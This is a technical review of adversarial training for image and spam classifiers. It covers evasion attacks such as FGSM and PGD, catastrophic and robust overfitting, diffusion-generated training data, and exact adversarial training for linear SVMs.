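# Adversarial training against evasion attacks: the role of model capacity and the limits beyond the training perturbation

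## Evasion attacks, adversarial training and the three claims

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or images of handwritten digits into the numerals 0 to 9. An evasion attack changes an input after training has finished so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the designer defends against such attacks by attacking the classifier while it is still learning and training it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. In a simpler variant, called retraining, the designer attacks a finished classifier, adds the adversarial examples to the data and trains again.

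How much adversarial training helps depends on the classifier and on the strength of the attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) summarized the early evidence on both points in three claims in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. Stating these claims precisely requires some terms, which are easiest to introduce using a spam filter as an example.

### A spam filter under attack

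In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues simulated a spammer trying to evade a filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message but could not delete anything, since the message still had to sell its product. The best strategy was to add the words most typical of legitimate mail, in order, until the total fell below the threshold. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer used this strategy.

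Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have altered into exactly that form, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages. It had an advantage that a real filter would lack, because the experiment assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer was attacking the ordinary filter. When the researchers ran more rounds, the contest never settled. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

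### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The spammer wanted spam to pass as legitimate mail. When there are more than two categories, an attacker can aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) pointed out that barely crossing the threshold is a poor goal, because the designer can undo it by moving the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker pushes the score as far into the wrong category as the budget allows.

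In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its trained parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the classifier, so they train a substitute on similar data, create adversarial examples against the substitute, and use them on the real target. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, treat security against white-box attacks as the stronger property, and security against attackers with less knowledge as a more tractable goal for systems in use. But Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled with the target classifier's answers, and their attacks succeeded almost as often as attacks with full knowledge.

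The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. It represents a practical limit, such as the need to keep an altered digit readable. A single number cannot express every such limit. For example, someone disguising a malicious PDF file can easily insert new objects but can seldom remove existing ones without corrupting the file. In adversarial training, the training epsilon limits the attacks that the designer simulates during training, and the test epsilon limits the attacks that the finished classifier faces. A real attacker may make changes larger than the training epsilon.

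### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker raises the first by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.4 and leaves the other two alone. The size of that change depends on which measure, or norm, is used.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
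| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.4 |

The spammer's limit of 20 words is an L0 budget, which restricts the number of changes but not their size. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than epsilon.

Much of the early evidence comes from MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5, turning any digit into the same uniformly grey square. Whatever label the classifier gives that square is wrong for nine of the ten digits, regardless of how it was trained. Bhagoji and colleagues kept their L-infinity budgets below 0.25 for this reason. In their pictures of a 7 under attack, the change begins to show at 0.15 and is very obvious above 0.2. A budget is meaningful only when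 its norm is specified. For an image made only of pure black and pure white pixels, the change to uniform grey measures 0.5 in L-infinity, 14 in L2 and 392 in L1.

Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most of the changes an attacker can make with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. A network with this rounding step and no adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a many-step white-box attack. A good result on MNIST at that budget is thus weak evidence that a defense will work on harder images, where no such trick is known.

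### Two standard attacks: FGSM and PGD

To attack a neural network, one looks for the change within the budget that does the most damage. Exact answers are usually out of reach, so most attacks follow the gradient. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives a worse answer on input $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, keeps only the direction:

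$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the gradient of the loss at three pixels is 0.02, −1.3 and 0.4, and epsilon is 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. It changes every pixel by the full epsilon, even those with little effect on their own, because the small effects of hundreds of pixels add up. If the loss were linear around $x$, no other change within epsilon in the L-infinity norm would increase it more. A neural network's loss is curved, so the direction that increases it most at $x$ may not do so a short distance away.

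Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget after each step. For an L-infinity budget, that means resetting any pixel that differs from its original value by more than epsilon to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They argued from this that PGD is about the strongest gradient-based attack, but acknowledged that there might be rare points with much higher loss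 that no run had found. They also described adversarial training as a contest in which the designer minimises the loss that the attacker maximises.

### Accuracy, capacity and the linear SVM

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack with a stated test epsilon, and it can be much lower. For example, Bhagoji and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and its clean accuracy was 97.7%. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.05 made the network misclassify about 42% of the inputs it had originally gotten right, which left a robust accuracy of roughly 57%. With an epsilon of 0.11, it misclassified about 92% of them, which left roughly 8%.

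A robust accuracy figure is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Against the same network, with an L2 budget of 1, a one-step gradient attack succeeded 41% of the time and a slower, optimisation-based attack about 65% of the time. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength instead of quoting a single figure, since the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs may be less accurate than others under stronger attacks.

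Capacity means how complicated a function a model can represent. Researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters, or by a network's width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers). A linear support vector machine, or linear SVM, has very little. It computes a weighted sum of the features, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result, so the boundary between them is always flat. Training looks for a flat boundary with a wide margin on either side, by minimising

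$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

where each label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. Small weights make the margin wide, the sum penalises training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, and $C$ sets the balance between the two. To recognise ten digits, one trains a separate score for each digit and picks the highest. On MNIST that comes to 7,850 parameters, against 89,610 for the small network above. The count does not capture the whole difference, however: images with more pixels would give the SVM more parameters, and its boundaries would still be flat.

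### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli trace the study of such attacks to the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many accounts give, when work on neural networks drew wide attention. The 2004 attacks relied on the simple form of the filter. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues introduced a more general method, which follows the gradient of the classifier's score step by step while staying within the budget. It applies to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks and SVMs with curved boundaries.

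In their demonstration, a linear SVM learned to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack then altered a 3 until the SVM labelled it a 7, although it barely looked like one. Their main test concerned PDF malware. The classifiers counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords. With the threshold set so that 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm, five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear SVM. Neural networks at first looked much more robust, but this was misleading because their scores were so flat over large regions that the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. Once the researchers added a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless files, the attack worked far better. They mentioned adding the attack samples to the training set as one possible remedy, but warned that any gain in security would probably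 bring more false alarms.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make image-recognition networks misclassify images, and that an example built against one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. They also tried adversarial training, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, which brought its error on unaltered test images below 1.2%. But each example required a computationally intensive optimisation, which kept experiments small.

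FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per example, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate fresh examples against the current state of the network throughout training. They gave clean and adversarial inputs equal weight. Adversarial training cut their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples, because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes add up. When the adversarially trained network did make a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

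### The three claims of 2017

By 2017 there was enough work of this kind to summarise, and Bhagoji and colleagues did so in a paper on another defence, which simplifies the data before training. The three claims take up two sentences of their review of earlier work. They wrote that adversarial training works "but needs high capacity classifiers to be effective", and that "its effectiveness reduces as the perturbation is increased beyond the one used for training", meaning as the test epsilon rises above the training epsilon. They also reported that in their own experiments retraining had "an extremely limited effect on increasing the robustness of linear SVMs".

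Bhagoji and colleagues credited both the claim about capacity and the claim about larger perturbations to each of three papers on neural networks, by Goodfellow, Tramèr, Mądry and their respective colleagues, but the three papers do not support the capacity claim equally well. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that withstanding strong attacks takes a significantly larger network than classifying unaltered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues widened their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer but also changed the rule for stopping training, so their result does not isolate the effect of size. Tramèr and colleagues only repeated a conjecture by Kurakin and others that resisting many-step attacks would take larger models.

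The claim about linear SVMs was based on a single appendix figure, for MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues read it as confirming that adversarial training depends on capacity, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect this. A network with enough hidden units can in principle keep its output constant around every training point while still producing different outputs at different points, which a linear model cannot do. That argument shows what a network can represent, but not whether training will find it. The figure also cannot establish why the SVM failed to improve, because an SVM differs from a neural network in how it learns as well as in its capacity. The sections below test each claim in turn, starting with the effect of adversarial training on a neural network.

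## How adversarial training changes a neural network

Ordinary training looks for weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that give a low average loss on the training inputs as they stand. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to each input. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

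$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\delta$ is the change to the input, $S$ is the set of all changes within the training epsilon, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ and their labels $y$. If training could bring this quantity close to zero, almost no attack within the budget would work, including attacks not yet invented, because the maximum covers every permitted change. In practice, training has to approximate the maximum with an attack such as PGD.

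### The training loop

With PGD as the attack, training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. For each input, start from a random point within the training epsilon and run PGD against the network with its current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.

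On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a training epsilon of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, they used a training epsilon of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, usually written 8/255, and seven PGD steps of 2. They saw no benefit in attacking an image from several starting points at once, since the image gets a new random start each time it is reused in training.

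Some designers attack only part of each batch. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They altered 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave each altered image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. They found that this worked better on ImageNet than altering the whole batch.

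Every attack step needs its own gradient calculation, so training with an attack of $K$ steps takes roughly $K$ times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran the original CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware, and it took about 83 hours. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, still describe adversarial training as the standard against which researchers measure new defences, and the computation it requires as the main obstacle to it. Their replacement for the attack takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched 40-step training on MNIST, but only for very small changes.

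### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 4 treats the altered inputs as fixed while it changes the weights. That looks like a mistake, because the most damaging change depends on the weights, and a network with new weights may have a different weak spot. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which it is not a mistake. For a single input, write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss after the change $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$ for the worst-case loss. If the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and is continuous, and a single change $\delta^*$ does the most damage, then

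$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. A small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss even though the attacker can respond.

Real networks do not meet these conditions. Many of their units output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged, which puts kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a change that is worse than its neighbours but not necessarily the worst in the budget. They argued that the theorem still holds for the part of the budget in which the change PGD found is the worst, so each step at least makes progress against that change. This guarantee is weaker and depends on the quality of the attack.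 *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a substantially suboptimal attack can produce a misleading update.

When several changes to an input are equally damaging, a training step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the step's size. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this with an example in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any of these changes would lower the worst-case loss.

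An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two weights, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and two attacks produce losses of $a + 2b$ and $a - 2b$. Both losses equal 1. The gradient of $a + 2b$ is (1, 2), so a training step based on that attack might lower $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2. The loss from that attack falls to 0.5, but the loss from the other attack rises to 1.3, which makes the worst case worse. Lowering $a$ alone would have reduced both losses. Finding a direction that reduces the worst-case loss requires knowing all the worst changes to the input, and PGD supplies only one.

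Latorre and colleagues designed a training method that avoids this error, but PGD training gave better results on networks with common components. They acknowledged that current theory cannot explain why. The case for step 4 is therefore mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A good direction at each step does not guarantee that adversarial training converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analysed a version in which the attacker and the designer take turns making their best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a stable and robust solution exists. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) had simulated a contest between a spammer and a filter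 that cycled in a similar way.

### How well PGD solves the attacker's problem

The main evidence that PGD approximates the true maximum well is that Mądry and colleagues reached similar losses from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at distinct points, about as far apart as random points within the budget. The loss dipped along a straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Damaging changes are therefore plentiful, and the loss is similar whichever one PGD finds.

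Giving the attacker more steps and more starting points still helps somewhat. On MNIST with a test epsilon of 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 93.2% of images correctly under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, but 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points.

Wong and colleagues checked this more directly with exact verification, which uses integer programming to determine whether any change within the budget can fool the network. This is practical only for small networks and small budgets. They trained a small MNIST network with PGD at an epsilon of 0.3 and tested it at 0.1. Its accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% under exact verification, so PGD failed to find an existing attack on only about 1% of the images. This is strong evidence that PGD is a reliable test, though only for a small network and at a third of the training epsilon.

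### What the network learns

The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. All three have the same design, and the training and test epsilons are both 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

If no change within epsilon can make the network misclassify an image, the boundary between that image's category and the others is more than epsilon away. After PGD training, therefore, at most 45.8% of the test images were more than epsilon from the boundary, compared with at most 3.5% after ordinary training. These figures are upper limits because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed. PGD training also lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points.

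The loss around the images also becomes flatter and straighter. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, so PGD's advantage over it roughly indicates how curved the loss is. PGD cut the ordinary network's accuracy by 29 points more than FGSM did, but the PGD-trained network's by only 10 points more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured curvature more directly, using the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This cosine, which they called gradient alignment, is 1 when the gradients point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.95 in a network that still had some resistance to PGD.

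On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found part of the change by inspecting the network's weights. The first layer had 32 filters, small patterns of weights that the network applies across the image. After adversarial training, the network used only three of them, and each set pixels below some brightness to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. When the researchers built such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so these filters cannot account for all of the robustness.

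Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that some image features help distinguish categories but can be reversed by a change people barely notice. An ordinary network relies on these features because they improve its accuracy. During adversarial training, the attack repeatedly alters them to point to the wrong label, so the network learns to rely on them less.

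Ilyas and colleagues altered training images until an ordinary network assigned them to a different category, then relabelled them with that category. To a person, the images still looked like their original categories, so the new labels seemed wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on unaltered test images with correct labels. The small changes must have contained patterns that also help to classify real images. This would explain why robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, since they ignore fragile features that carry useful information.

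In a newer account, Gorton and Lewis suggested in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, a change aimed at one feature also disturbs others. Researchers cannot easily measure this overlap in a large network, so they train a second model to rebuild the network's internal activity from a small number of separate features. The more accurate the reconstruction, the less the features overlap.

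Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that Gorton and Lewis found adversarial training made features easier to separate, and that larger training epsilons strengthened the effect. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they improved adversarial training in other ways. But both results are correlations, and less tangled features could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. The two accounts are also compatible, because a network could both store its features in overlapping directions and rely on fragile features.

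### False success against weak attacks

The FGSM-trained network in the table classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, but essentially no PGD examples. Someone who tested it only with FGSM would have concluded that the defence worked almost perfectly, even though the network was no safer than an undefended one.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that training on a one-step attack gave an ImageNet network little protection against an iterative attack, which takes many small steps. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the category to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At a test epsilon of 16/255, the trained network's accuracy under this attack was 73.9%, close to its 77.6% on clean images and far above the undefended network's 29.5%. Under the iterative version of the attack, its accuracy fell to 1.5%,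 compared with 0.7% for the undefended network. Even at a test epsilon of 2/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the iterative attack only from 23.3% to 29.1%.

They found that iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks. They took images that fooled one undefended Inception v3 network and tried them on a second, trained from a different random start. Only 13% of the iterative examples also fooled the second, compared with 56% of the FGSM examples. They saw some consolation in this, because an attacker without access to the model might gain little from the attacks that one-step training fails to stop.

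Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained on FGSM examples could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Their Inception v3 network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM examples with an epsilon of 8/255. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate a simple, predictable change to the image, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the change itself. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It probably also happened in the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table, which scored higher on FGSM examples than on clean images.

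Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared when the attack was iterative, presumably because iterative attacks change the input in more varied ways. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against using FGSM with the correct label to measure robustness. But preventing label leaking does not make one-step training effective. The network that scored 1.5% had trained on an attack that never used the correct label.

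### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because it takes little compute, and in 2020 Wong and colleagues made it work by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget instead of from the image itself. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with training and test epsilons of 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
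|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

In the runs that ended with no robustness, the network had first become robust and then abruptly lost it. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

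Andriushchenko and Flammarion examined one such collapse around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss had become so irregular that the gradient at an image no longer indicated how the loss would change a short distance away. FGSM therefore stopped finding damaging changes, which raised the network's accuracy against it.

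Andriushchenko and Flammarion also rejected Wong and colleagues' explanation that random starts help by exposing the network to a wider variety of changes. To test it, they restricted PGD training to changes that move every pixel by exactly epsilon, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the variety made no difference. They argued instead that a random start makes the average change smaller, and that the gradient is a better guide over short distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with a smaller step of 7/255 and no randomness did almost as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% and 45.60%).

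Random starts therefore only postpone the problem. With them, the largest epsilon at which FGSM training worked rose from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a small network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small random changes in the pixels. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a single responsible filter in deeper networks, so they added a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. This prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

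*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why the network does not recover. Pan trained a network on FGSM examples and saved its weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of past weights. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the running average to the collapsed network. Along the way, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about 70%. Because training adjusts the weights only according to the training loss, there was little to push them back. This fits the findings about gradient alignment. When the one-step attack no longer finds damaging changes, the loss on its examples no longer shows that robustness has fallen.

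Because the running average stayed robust while the current weights collapsed, Pan reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this reset with an improved one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs, and none of the four new runs collapsed. These runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, about the same as the 50.49% of PGD training with averaged weights. Four runs are too few to rule out further collapses, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually deteriorates too. Something must be driving the weights steadily in that direction, and a flat training loss does not explain it.

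Two other papers describe the collapse in terms of what the network learns or forgets. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a trigger planted in its training data. The pattern that FGSM adds to each image would act as the trigger, much as it does in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has almost completely forgotten features that several categories share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Neither finding rules out Pan's account, because a network could forget shared features as its weights drift.

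### Robust overfitting and generated training data

Training on a strong attack usually avoids a sudden collapse in robust accuracy, but a slower decline can still occur. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this decline in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy on test images begins to fall, although the loss on the attacked training images continues to improve and clean accuracy stays steady. The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the weights that did best on held-out images.

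Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent this decline. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a gradient-alignment penalty to train on FGSM examples for 200 epochs without a collapse, but training for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images. They concluded that the two problems need separate solutions. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* nevertheless proposes that both problems share a mechanism, in which the network forgets shared features gradually in robust overfitting and almost all at once in catastrophic overfitting.

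Extra training images are now the main way to limit robust overfitting. Huang and colleagues describe images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, as arguably the most effective remedy to date. The diffusion model can learn from the original training set, so the method requires no new photographs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results they compiled, with an epsilon of 8/255 in both training and testing. The numbers in the WRN networks' names stand for depth and width; ViT-B/2 is a different type of network.

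| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

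With a million generated images, doubling the length of training slightly improved robust accuracy, whereas robust overfitting would have lowered it. Network size does not explain the eight-point gain, because the network trained without generated images was deeper than the one trained with a million. However, the training methods differed in other ways, and the highest scores in the table come from different networks and longer training as well as more images. The ImageNet comparison is closer because the same two networks were trained with and without generated images. At an epsilon of 4/255, generated images raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% for one network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for the other.

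The reason generated images help so much is less clear. Earlier work mostly credited their quality, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. They note that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that a network trained on them can classify well using fewer dimensions of its internal representation. They obtained a further gain by training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 95.13% accuracy on clean images, about the same as the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. Under AutoAttack, with perturbations no larger than the training epsilon, its accuracy fell to 72.03%.

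## Exact results for linear classifiers

PGD can only approximate the most damaging change to a neural network's input. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives that change exactly, so researchers can study adversarial training without wondering whether a stronger attack exists.

### The worst change to a linear score

A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$. The input's margin is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, where $y$ is the true label, +1 or −1, so the margin is positive when the classifier is right. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w \cdot \delta$, and the attacker wants to lower the margin as far as the budget allows.

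With an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every feature by the full epsilon in the direction that reduces the margin. With an L2 budget, the attacker moves the input perpendicularly towards the decision boundary. With an L1 budget, the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight. In each case the margin falls by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the size of the weights measured in the dual of the attack's norm. The table shows the best attacks on an input with label +1 when the weights are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 and epsilon is 0.1.

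| Attack norm | Best change | Dual norm of the weights | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | L1: 1.0 | 0.1 |
| L2 | (−0.088, +0.044, −0.015) | L2: 0.68 | 0.068 |
| L1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | L-infinity: 0.6 | 0.06 |

The L-infinity attack is the same as FGSM. A linear score has no curvature, so further PGD steps do not strengthen the attack and catastrophic overfitting cannot happen.

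A linear SVM uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, which never falls when the margin falls. The worst loss within the budget is therefore the loss at the lowest margin, and adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

This step removes the attacker's maximisation from the problem. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) apply the same step to other convex losses that never increase with the margin. The resulting problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. If this kind of adversarial training gives a poor linear classifier, the reason cannot be a weak attack or a bad local minimum.

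### What an ordinary SVM already defends against

An ordinary SVM also penalises large weights, but its penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, is outside the hinge and applies once, however many training points lie near the boundary. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside the hinge, where it counts only for training points that the attacker can push below a margin of 1. If there are $k$ such points, the penalties add up to $k\epsilon\|w\|_*$. A loss can include both kinds of penalty, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) analyses one with an L1 penalty inside and a squared L2 penalty outside.

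The outside penalty also corresponds to an attacker, though a different one. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that if no flat boundary separates the training data perfectly, then

$$\min_{w,b}\; \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 \le c}\; \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big)$$

is equivalent to

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\|w\|_2 + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

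The attacker in the first problem has a single budget, $c$, to divide among all the training points. The second problem is an SVM. The usual version squares the norm, which only changes the constant that gives the same solution. The result also holds for other norms, with the attacker's changes measured in one norm and the weights in its dual.

The proof depends on the shape of the hinge loss. Every linear boundary misclassifies at least one training point. The loss on that point is already positive, so any further decrease in its margin raises the loss by the same amount. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that point adds $c\|w\|_2$ to the total loss. Spreading the budget over several points cannot add more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

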